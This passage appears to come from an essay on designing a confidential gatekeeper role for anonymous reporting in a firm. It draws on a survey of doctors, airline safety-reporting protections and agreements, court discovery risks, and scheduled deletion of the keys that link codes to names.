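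The gatekeeper could protect a friend by accepting a weak excuse, or send an enemy's case forward. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed roughly 120 doctors about hospital reviews that can follow anonymous reports. About 62% described the process as inconsistent, only 28% said they were always told when someone filed a report, and one wrote that the "chair targets enemies". Doctors with a grievance were probably more likely to take part, but these are the abuses to expect when one person decides in private.

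Fixed rules, like those in an escrow, reduce the gatekeeper's power, but they can't determine whether an excuse is true. The firm could have two gatekeepers, at least one chosen by employees, and require a written reason for each decision. It could also publish how many cases they open, close and send on. Airlines can draw on the pilots' union for this role, but a firm without a union or works council may have nobody whom both management and employees trust.

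The hardest objection is that someone may later demand the names the gatekeeper holds. The US Congress passed a law to protect safety information that airlines voluntarily give the FAA, and an FAA order keeps flight data out of freedom-of-information releases, with some exceptions. No comparable law protects a sales department's records. If the pump buyers sue, a court could order the firm to produce the gatekeeper's notes, including what the 30 people admitted, so the gatekeeper shouldn't promise those people complete confidentiality.

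If one setting can turn codes back into names, including in past cases, a new manager could be as likely to identify people as a court, and a promise from the previous management offers little protection. Unionized airlines write their ban on discipline into an agreement with the pilots. Such terms took a long time to settle. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes about ten years of discussion and rule-making before the FAA issued its 2004 guidance.

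The firm can make a similar agreement with its staff and delete the key and notes for each closed case on a fixed schedule. It has to set that schedule before any dispute arises, because US courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The sales messages will remain in the archive, but a new manager would have to run the search again to rebuild the list.
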